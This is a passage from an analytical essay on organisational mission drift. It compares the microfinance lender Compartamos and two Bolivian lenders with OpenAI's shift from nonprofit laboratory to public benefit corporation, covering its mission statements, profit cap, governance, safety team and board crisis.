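The best-known critic was Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank and shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with it. In an interview reposted in NextBillion's *Online Extra*, he objected to hearing Compartamos and microfinance mentioned in the same sentence. "Microcredit was created to fight the money lender, not to become the money lender," he said. Chuck Waterfield, who supplied software to microfinance lenders, accused Compartamos of "monopolistic exploitation of the poor", according to NextBillion's *Poor people, rich returns*.

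Supporters pointed to the number of people Compartamos lent to, which grew from 60,000 in 2000 to over 800,000 by 2007. According to Cull and colleagues, supporters argued that many of these customers would otherwise have had worse options. A profitable lender might also persuade ordinary investors, who had far more money than donors, to invest in microfinance around the world.

ACCION added that the proceeds came from the financial markets and not from poor clients. This was true, but CGAP replied that investors had paid so much because they expected the high profits, which came from interest payments, to continue. CGAP accepted that the price was also raised by the shortage of Mexican shares available to foreign funds and by Compartamos's banking licence, which would soon let it take cheap deposits. Neither factor cost the borrowers anything. CGAP also found no improper diversion of aid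 money to private investors, who had paid for their own shares.

The commentator Salmon (2007), in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*, summed up the report's answer to whether the profits came at poor people's expense as "yes". CGAP, however, seriously doubted that the company had given clients' interests enough weight, but acknowledged not knowing what the managers had considered or why they made their choices.

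The main factual question is whether Compartamos could have grown as fast with lower rates. After 2000 many public and socially minded funds wanted to invest in good microfinance lenders, and CGAP was almost certain that Compartamos had turned some of them away. Their money could have replaced part of the profit from borrowers, but new shares would have diluted the existing owners' stakes and control. The managers also had a less selfish reason. They wanted to attract commercial investors to prove to Mexican bankers that microfinance was a real business.

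An experiment with the bank's female clients partly supports the critics. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Interest Rate Sensitivity Among Village Banking Clients in Mexico* reports that lower rates led to more loans, larger loans and more new borrowers, but did not increase profits in the short term. Cheaper loans would therefore have helped the company reach more women, if somebody had supplied the capital, but its shareholders had no immediate financial reason to want lower rates.

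This was an unusual kind of goal displacement because the practice itself hardly changed. The founders had adopted high interest rates to reach more women. After 2000 the same rates also made shareholders rich, and the company didn't need to announce a new policy. Comparing only its prices before and after the conversion would not have revealed the shift in purpose.

Borrowers had no vote on any of this. The three institutions with a public purpose held two-thirds of the shares, and CGAP found their failure to insist on the clients' interests more troubling than most other questions about the company. They may have failed to do so because they shared in the gains and had charitable uses for the money. ACCION, for example, could do more good elsewhere with $135 million than with a smaller sum.

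CGAP also criticised itself for setting no conditions on future interest rates or profits in its 1996 grant. It had trusted the founders' motives, or else future competition, to keep both within reason. After the sale, the three institutions held just under half of the shares but kept effective control when they voted together. The new shareholders had paid 27 times the company's annual earnings, so they could expect a decent return only if profits rose well above those of 2006.

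### What average loan size shows

Researchers rarely know how poor a lender's customers are, so most use its average loan size as a proxy. Almost every lender reports this figure, and poor people can usually repay only small loans. If the average rises, the lender may be leaving poor customers for richer ones. Researchers often also look at the share of women among borrowers, the share of loans in rural areas, and the use of group loans, in which borrowers guarantee each other's repayments.

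At Compartamos the average loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, and some critics took this as a sign of drift. CGAP was not convinced, because the company had decided that its limit on first loans was needlessly low, and when it offered new clients a range of amounts, almost all chose the largest. CGAP said it would want evidence that branches were moving to richer neighbourhoods before concluding that the company had abandoned the poor.

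A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a lender starts with 100 poor borrowers, each with a loan of $100. A few years later it has 150 borrowers and an average loan of $200. Any of these histories would produce that result:

| What the lender did | Loans now | Average loan | Poor borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave existing clients larger repeat loans and took on new poor clients | 100 of $250, 50 of $100 | $200 | 150 |
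| Kept its existing clients and added better-off ones | 100 of $100, 50 of $400 | $200 | 100 |
| Replaced some poor clients with better-off ones | 75 of $100, 75 of $300 | $200 | 75 |

In the first history, the average loan doubles only because existing clients borrow more the next time. All of the borrowers are poor, and there are 50% more of them than before. In the second, the lender may be using profits on large loans to cover losses on small ones. This is called cross-subsidy, and it may be the only way a lender without grants can keep serving the poorest. Only the lender in the third history has given up on some of the people it was meant to serve. Average loan size can also mislead when comparing regions, because a lender in a region with few very poor people will make larger loans than one elsewhere, however hard it looks for poor clients.

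Loan size can also miss a real problem. In 2005 the average Compartamos loan was 5.4 per cent of Mexico's national income per head, while the median for microfinance lenders worldwide was 43.5 per cent. CGAP warns that this comparison can make Mexican clients look poorer than they are, because Mexico's average income is relatively high and very unequally shared. Even so, a researcher using loan size alone would have rated Compartamos among the lenders most committed to serving the poor, at the same time as Yunus was calling it a moneylender. He objected to the price of the loans and how the company used its profit, which loan size does not measure.

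### Studies of many lenders

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) compared 124 microfinance lenders in 49 countries. After adjusting the lenders' accounts for subsidies and other distortions, it found that more than half were profitable. Simple correlations gave little sign that lenders had to abandon poor customers to make money.

The researchers found a trade-off when they separated the lenders by method. Village banks, which lend through large groups with some self-government, lost money as a class. Their average loan was about $150, and 88 per cent of their customers were women. Lenders that dealt with individuals made a small profit on average. Their average loan was $1,220, and 46 per cent of their customers were women. Poor people also tended to make up a smaller share of larger lenders' customers. But among established individual lenders, the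 researchers found some evidence of "reverse mission drift", in which higher profits were associated with poorer customers.

These results are seriously limited as evidence about drift because the database contained only one observation for each lender. It could show how lenders differed, but not how any of them changed. A profitable lender with large loans might have drifted away from the poor, or might have served shopkeepers from the start. The sample also over-represented lenders that cared about their finances, and the researchers expected sharper trade-offs among other lenders.

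Mersland and Strøm tracked lending over time, using rating agencies' reports on 379 lenders in 74 countries. The data ran from 1998 to 2008 and included more than 1,100 observations of average loan size. After adjusting for price differences between countries, they found that the average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income per head in developing countries had almost doubled. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Group lending and rural lending became somewhat more common, though lenders reported a weaker preference for lending to women.

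They then found, using regressions, that loans were larger where profit and cost per customer were higher, and that cost mattered more. A lender needs larger loans to cover higher costs, so a more efficient lender can afford to make smaller ones. The pursuit of profit can push a lender towards richer customers, but Mersland and Strøm conclude that better efficiency had offset this pressure across the industry.

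Their study is good evidence against the claim that commercial microfinance in general abandoned the poor in those years. It is weaker evidence about any particular lender, because some may have moved towards richer customers while others moved towards poorer ones, and the average would not show either change. Lenders also sought ratings mainly to attract outside funding, so the sample is not random. The agencies usually collected about four years of figures at a time, which is short for a process that may take decades.

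In 2008, Cull and colleagues studied a larger sample of 346 lenders with nearly 18 million borrowers and found that nonprofits generally served poorer people than for-profit lenders did. The lenders that concentrated on the poorest charged the highest fees but also had particularly high costs, so investors seeking the largest return had little reason to fund them. Compartamos was unusual in making huge profits from tiny loans. The findings suggest that much of the difference in whom nonprofits and for-profits serve comes from which lenders can attract investors.

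Microfinance seems to have attracted less private money than its supporters hoped. Morduch and Ogden (2024) write in *What Win-Win Lost* that the sector settled on interest rates high enough to attract long-term investment from governments, foundations and social investors, but too low to cover all its costs. They call this a reasonable compromise but complain that the industry is not open about it. If they are right, many lenders still depend on backers who accept less than a full commercial return, despite decades of talk about financial independence.

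### Two Bolivian lenders and their staff

The microfinance industry's worry about mission drift goes back to 1992, when the Bolivian nonprofit PRODEM turned its lending business into a shareholder-owned bank, BancoSol. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares BancoSol with Caja Los Andes, another Bolivian lender that grew out of a nonprofit a few years later. Both had to help the poor and earn a profit, but they hired and trained their loan officers differently.

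BancoSol hired experienced people from social work and banking and expected them to learn from each other. Instead they formed camps that disagreed about how to treat clients, and the conflict damaged the bank. Caja Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little work experience and trained them all in the same careful way of lending. These recruits had no earlier professional loyalty, and they came to think of themselves as good microlenders. Battilana and Dorado concluded that a lender with two purposes needs a shared organisational identity, and that early hiring and training do much to create one.

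This comparison covers only two organisations, and they differed in other ways. BancoSol began by lending to groups and Caja Los Andes to individuals, so their loan officers did different work. Cull and colleagues note that BancoSol later switched to individual loans as well. Training staff to care above all about doing the job properly also carries the risk Merton described, that they come to value the procedure more than the people it should help. Staff who get on well can still drift from the mission together. BancoSol's quarrels were damaging, but they brought the conflict between its two purposes into the open.

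### How far the case fits AI companies

An AI developer that hires safety researchers from universities and product managers from technology companies, and leaves them to work out their differences, takes the same risk BancoSol did. Compartamos's history also suggests examining an AI company's ownership well before it sells shares to the public. CGAP thought that the tension between social and commercial aims began when private investors came in, seven years before the offering, and that the offering only made it obvious. Anthropic, too, had outside investors long before any share offering.

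A nonprofit's large stake in a company is also a weaker safeguard than it looks if the nonprofit needs the company to be profitable. ACCION and the original Compartamos nonprofit were in that position, and so is OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Such an owner may still vote against a profitable but harmful policy, though doing so leaves it with less money for its charitable work.

Frontier AI companies need far more capital than Compartamos did. Donors started Compartamos with about $6 million, and CGAP could plausibly argue that the lender might have grown more slowly or taken money from more patient investors. A company training frontier AI models needs billions of dollars, and few patient investors can supply that much. Competition may also work differently in AI. CGAP hoped that rival lenders would bring down interest rates, which would have helped borrowers. Rival AI developers may bring down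 prices too, but they may also cut short safety testing to release a model first, and the people harmed might not be customers.

The biggest difference between microfinance and frontier AI is measurement. Microfinance researchers argued about what a rise in average loan size meant, but they broadly agreed that the purpose was to serve poor people, and hundreds of lenders reported their average loan size. An AI developer that promises to benefit humanity has no comparable agreed measure. Its number of users could show that it is spreading benefits or risks, and a delayed release could mean that it is being cautious or that the model does not work yet.

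## OpenAI's purpose from nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. It is now a public benefit corporation that investors value at more than a trillion dollars, under a nonprofit that appoints its directors. The wording of its mission, its legal structure and its conduct have all changed since 2015, but at different times. OpenAI announced that it would change its approach to openness before it did so, but it continued to state its original promise about money in its tax returns for years after taking on investors.

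### The founding promise and the Charter

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) set out to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to build value for everyone rather than shareholders. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors had pledged $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI’s long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024), OpenAI used the same phrase about financial return in its 2016 application to be a tax-exempt charity, so the tax authority, like donors and recruits, had reason to rely on that commitment.

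The 2015 announcement on OpenAI's website no longer includes the word "safely". It now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the announcement the day it came out, ends the sentence with "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same wording. OpenAI does not mark the edit. The word limited the founders' commitment to sharing, so anyone who reads only the current version will think they promised more openness than they did.

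OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It expected to need substantial resources, and expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter does not repeat the phrase about financial return from OpenAI's 2015 announcement.

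### Nine tax returns

American charities must describe their mission every year in a return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The software developer Simon Willison collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). He points out that they have some legal weight, because the IRS can use them to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

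| Tax year | What the mission statement contained or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; "help the world build safe AI technology"; "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018–2019 | Dropped the sentence about open sharing |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI would now "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI itself |
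| 2022–2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with one sentence, that AGI should benefit "all of humanity" |

Press accounts of these changes are not always accurate. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that every return before the latest contained the word "safely". But the mission in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 does not include the word, and Willison found that it first appeared in 2022. The nine returns also contain six versions of the mission, so it changed five times, not six. Gioino's broader point still holds, because every earlier version mentioned "safe AI technology" and the 2024 version does not mention safety at all.

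Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the deletion. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* presents his view that the new wording explicitly signals that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He also worries that if neither the nonprofit nor the company has a mission that mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

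However, the new sentence repeats the mission in the Charter, which OpenAI had published seven years before it filed the 2024 return. A little below the old text, the 2020 return also describes the mission as developing AGI that benefits humanity. In an explanation that Gioino quotes, OpenAI said it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", a phrase it had used since 2019. The 2024 return's list of the year's achievements still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and describes a new safety committee.

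The deletion of "safely" is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI changed its mind about safety in 2025. It may have replaced an old text with its standard one. But Ebrahim's practical worry is better founded than his claim about motives, because the tax return now gives the mission sentence without the specific safety commitments that accompany it in the Charter.

In its tax return for 2023, which Altman signed on 13 November 2024, OpenAI still told the IRS that it had no need to generate a financial return. About six weeks earlier, it had raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company. OpenAI dropped the claim from its next return, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, after the restructuring was complete, but the claim had stopped being accurate well before then.

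### The capped-profit company

Even before OpenAI was founded, Altman had imagined combining charity with private reward. In a 2015 email reproduced in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, he suggested that the technology could belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it would be paid like the staff of a successful start-up.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

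Under the cap, an early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The investor would keep all of a $400 million return, but $2 billion of a $3 billion return would go to the nonprofit.

A cap this high matters only if the company is extraordinarily successful, but some companies are. Compartamos's 2007 share sale valued the company at about $1.5 billion, 250 times the $6 million its shareholders had paid in. A cap like OpenAI's would have sent $900 million of that to Compartamos's original nonprofit.

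OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives two reasons for the cap: to remove the incentive to capture value without limit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous", and to share the benefits. The nonprofit could override the company's commercial interests and even cancel its obligations to shareholders. On paper, this was a much stricter arrangement than an ordinary public benefit corporation.

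### How the cap ended and nonprofit control survived

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would own shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health, education and science. Former employees, academics and nonprofit groups opposed the plan in an open letter whose title came from OpenAI's incorporation papers, which said that the organisation did not exist for anyone's private gain. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation but the nonprofit would stay in control.

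OpenAI went ahead with the restructuring on those terms in October 2025, calling it a recapitalisation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns.

| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% |

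The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors, although its share of the company's value is only 26 per cent. Ebrahim argues that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control, and Gioino repeats the claim, but this confuses ownership with control. Ebrahim's stronger objection is that the people supervising the company were mostly supervising themselves, because all but one of the directors sat on both boards when he wrote.

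Ebrahim also thinks the Foundation should have received more. When Health Net, a Californian nonprofit health plan, became a for-profit insurer in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80 per cent of its equity to a separate charitable foundation. But Health Net did not need tens of billions of dollars in new capital, and giving the Foundation 80 per cent of OpenAI would have left little for the investors and staff who already had claims on the company.

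Ending the profit cap also changed which outcomes would make the nonprofit rich. In a simplified example, investors put in $1 billion under a 100-times cap, so the first $100 billion of profit goes to them and the rest to the nonprofit. The table compares that arrangement with one in which the nonprofit simply holds a 26 per cent stake.

| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
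|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | About $35 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

OpenAI's actual caps were more complicated. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would improve its position in the bottom row. Even so, the change probably leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well, and worse off if AGI brings in the enormous profits that the cap was meant to redirect.

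The exchange immediately benefited the nonprofit. At the end of 2024 it had one employee and less than $15 million in assets on its own books. A year later OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, which the nonprofit could start to use without waiting for investors to reach their caps. But the caps were also meant to weaken the temptation to release a dangerous model for profit, which a larger endowment does not do.

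### From open research to a widely used product

OpenAI's first well-known departure from openness came in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

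OpenAI did not release the GPT-3 model itself in 2020. According to its tax return for that year, approved developers could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI reviewed every app before it went live. This gave OpenAI a way to stop abuse and a product to sell. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI had said in its Charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, but it did not give competition as a reason.

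In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone could download, its first open language models since GPT-2, though they were not its most capable. But its understanding of openness has changed. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) states the aim of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", which mostly means as users of OpenAI's products. By that measure OpenAI has done very well. *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (Christopher) reports that more than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT in June 2026. They can benefit from the model but cannot inspect it, change it or run their own copy. A scientist reading the 2015 announcement might have expected to do all three. This case fits well with Gioia and colleagues' idea that an organisation's members can keep the same words while their meaning shifts.

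Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing each generation so that society can adapt to it. Calling the worry misplaced is a little unfair to OpenAI, because nobody knew in early 2019 how people would use such a model, and holding it back for nine months did the public little harm.

### Microsoft and the other backers

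When OpenAI set up the subsidiary, it replaced many donors with one dominant supplier. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion by 2024, and provided the cloud computing OpenAI used to train its models. In return, it received a share of future profits and rights to use the technology. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board when it invested, so the arrangement fits well with what Philip Selznick called informal co-optation. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and the directors soon took him back.

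OpenAI has since tried to rely less on Microsoft. City AM's *OpenAI eyes $1 trillion IPO as soon as 2026* lists this among the reported motives for selling shares to the public. Two months after the recapitalisation, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, and in March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion. Information Age's *OpenAI files for US public offering* reports that in April Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue and made its licence to OpenAI's models non-exclusive.

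No single investor can now threaten OpenAI as Microsoft could have in 2019. But resource dependence involves what an organisation's backers want as well as how many it has, so OpenAI's mission is not necessarily safer. Its investors all want roughly the same thing, a return on very large sums, and several also sell it chips or computing power. They may disagree about prices and contracts but still agree that OpenAI should grow.

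### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team, and OpenAI gave it four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI also promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. This commitment was unusually exact for a company whose mission is so hard to measure.

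Both leaders resigned in May 2024, less than a year later. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to launching products. Others familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received anything near the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

In the same month OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee of its board. According to the 2024 return, the committee spent 90 days drawing up recommendations on matters including independent governance, security and transparency, and OpenAI adopted them all. The return also lists new safety research, including a method for teaching models to reason about written safety rules. Safety work clearly continued, but a committee that reviews the company's models does a different job from a team trying to solve a problem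 that those models do not yet pose. The team's work is easier to postpone when a product needs the same chips.

Leike's account may be incomplete, because he had lost an internal argument and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI had promised his team a fixed share of computing power but has not published how much the team received, which could have settled the matter. OpenAI later closed another group, its mission alignment team, according to Ebrahim, who cites the newsletter Platformer. That team had helped staff and the public understand the mission, so its closure is weaker evidence about technical safety research than the similar name suggests.

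### Advertising

In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for American adults who used the free version or an $8-a-month subscription. It said that advertisers would not influence the chatbot's answers or receive users' conversations. It had postponed the project a little earlier during what Altman called a "code red", which Fortune's *Why is OpenAI CEO Sam Altman not excited about being CEO* describes as an eight-week push to improve OpenAI's models while other initiatives waited.

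OpenAI's defence is that adverts let people use ChatGPT who could not or would not pay for it. This is plausible, given how few users pay. OpenAI told investors in the autumn of 2026 that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, which is 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. A company that wants to reach everyone must find the money to serve the other 91.5 per cent, and charging advertisers is a form of the cross-subsidy that some microfinance lenders use.

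However, advertising rewards a company for holding people's attention and learning what they want, and many users tell ChatGPT things they would not type into a search engine. Managers who adopted advertising to reach more people may keep it for profit, as with Compartamos's interest rates.

So far there is more evidence of OpenAI's ambitions for advertising than of their effect. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI expected adverts to be its largest source of revenue by 2030. By November, though, Brockman was saying that most revenue came from businesses, up from about 30 per cent (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). If revenue from businesses keeps growing faster than other revenue, OpenAI may depend on advertising much less than it planned.

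### The delayed share offering

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. It said that it had not decided when to list, and that some of what it wanted to do was probably easier as a private company. In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety" this would be an ill-advised moment, and that OpenAI felt no pressure to go ahead.

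If safety was the real reason for the delay, that is some evidence that OpenAI will give up easier access to money for its mission. He gave that reason in the same month that OpenAI paused some work on its most capable models after an incident in training. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Garfinkle accepts that the safety fears are valid, but wonders whether a frightening future is easier to talk about than present concerns.

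The company's finances are one such concern. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relies on CNBC for its account of the funding round, reports that OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in share-based pay. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion that autumn at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, though Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts the amount at $11 billion. Both figures for the amount raised come from unnamed sources.

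In November Brockman agreed that OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027. In the remarks Perez reports, he talked about the progress of the business and did not mention safety. OpenAI could be waiting for both business and safety reasons, but only the listing itself will show whether it sets any safety condition for going ahead.

### Did the mission require the money?

OpenAI has argued since 2018 that its mission requires a lot of money. In its Charter, it maintains that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Donors cannot pay for frontier models, and investors who can will want a return. On this view, the for-profit company, the removal of the cap on investors' returns and the product revenue all serve the original mission.

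The claim that donations could not have paid for this is hard to dispute. OpenAI has said that it received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, together about an eighth of the $1 billion pledged in 2015. In all of 2024, the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions. Investors have put in more than $180 billion, and OpenAI still loses money. At the rate of its losses in the third quarter of 2026, the full $1 billion would have lasted about eight days.

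It is less certain that OpenAI had to make each structural change to raise the money. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion under the capped arrangement, so a limit on returns did not stop OpenAI from raising large sums. Investors in 2024 did insist on removing the cap, and much larger sums followed, which supports OpenAI's case for ordinary shares. The fundraising record does not similarly support ending nonprofit control. OpenAI had included that change in its plan to attract capital, but dropped it in May 2025 and raised $122 billion in a single round less than a year later, so its investors were evidently willing to accept a nonprofit that chose the directors.

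OpenAI's need for money does not prove its premise that it had to compete at the frontier. The Charter allowed for success through helping others. Had OpenAI stayed small, it would probably have had less influence over how other companies test and release their models. But its success also made competing more expensive. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, rivals spent far more on similar products, and OpenAI then needed more money to keep up. OpenAI had helped to start the kind of race its Charter warned against, one that left too little time for safety.

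Altman's *Our principles* extends the old argument. He concedes that buying so much computing power on a relatively small revenue looks strange, and explains it by OpenAI's belief in "universal prosperity". This explanation may be sincere, but it would justify almost any expansion. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* suggests that the principles are probably also an indirect answer to criticism of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

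The Charter, which is still on OpenAI's website, specifies a situation in which OpenAI would have to give something up, because it promises to stop competing with a safer rival and help it instead. *Our principles* contains no equivalent. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he does not say what would trigger them. A laboratory funded by donations could have kept the Charter's promise by sending its researchers to work for the rival, whereas OpenAI would now have to explain that decision to investors who have given it more than $180 billion.

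## Who could hold OpenAI to its mission: the board, the attorneys general and the courts

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to enforce its mission, and so did the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Elon Musk, a former donor, claimed a right to enforce it too. All of them acted between November 2023 and May 2026. The directors backed down within five days, the attorneys general won part of what OpenAI's critics wanted, and a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

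### The board in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board had more freedom than the board of almost any other technology company. It oversaw the nonprofit and all its for-profit subsidiaries. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose because it has no shareholders. No investor could vote OpenAI's directors out, and a simple majority of them could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft or anyone else.

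Four of the six directors used that power on 17 November 2023. They were Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that Sam Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no examples.

Candour matters a great deal on such a board, because part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. WSOC-TV reported that she and McCauley were among several witnesses at the 2026 Musk trial who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. This testimony supports the reason the directors gave in 2023, though they waited too long to explain it to the people whose support they needed.

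More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed the letter too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him still on the board. The new directors came mostly from big technology companies and senior government posts.

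The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make employees work for his replacement. Employees also had a financial reason to want him back, since many owned shares and had been given few chances to sell them. The Harvard chapter reports that outside investors were withdrawing from a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing them at zero. When the sale went ahead in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. (This is an increase of 176 per cent, not nearly 300 per cent as the chapter states.) OpenAI also needed Microsoft's servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that its work would be "effectively paralyzed" without them.

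According to the staff letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a defensible reading of the Charter, under which OpenAI could fulfil its mission by helping others achieve it. But Microsoft's offer to hire the staff took away the directors' best reason for holding out, because staff who moved there would have built much the same models in an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it.

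It is less clear that this was a conflict between safety and profit. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal had followed a breakdown of trust and not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the board that commissioned it had replaced the one being reviewed. Still, the directors who dismissed Altman had never publicly claimed that he was about to release something dangerous. Some of the employees who signed the letter may have wanted to protect their shares, and others may simply have trusted Altman more than directors who would not explain their decision, but we cannot tell from the signatures how many had each motive.

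The attempt to remove Altman also weakened the board for the future. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, his removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, which at first included ending the nonprofit's control.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

The people a charity exists to help are usually too scattered to supervise it, so American states give the job to their attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in California, including those incorporated elsewhere.

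The lawyer Rose Chan Loui describes a nonprofit's purpose as a binding commitment to the public. A charity that wants to use its existing assets for a different purpose has to ask a court, and the attorney general takes part in the case. The court applies the cy pres doctrine, whose name comes from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible":

1. The charity must show that its purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful.
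2. If it can show this, it must use the assets for a charitable purpose reasonably close to the original one.

As Chan Loui understood it, OpenAI defended its December 2024 plan by arguing that giving up control of the company would change the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose, because its charitable spending would still benefit humanity. She thought this argument was plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity was overseeing the development of AGI.

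OpenAI could also have argued that its purpose had become impracticable, since investors would no longer fund it on the old terms. Chan Loui answered that OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it first, and that OpenAI could still pursue that purpose more slowly. No court decided who was right. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and the attorneys general spent the following months negotiating conditions.

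The attorneys general had a strong bargaining position. OpenAI raised $40 billion in April 2025 on terms under which it might have to return $20 billion if it did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. A lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than that, so OpenAI could have lost money even if it won. The board had no comparable financial leverage in 2023, and it depended on OpenAI's staff, which the attorneys general did not.

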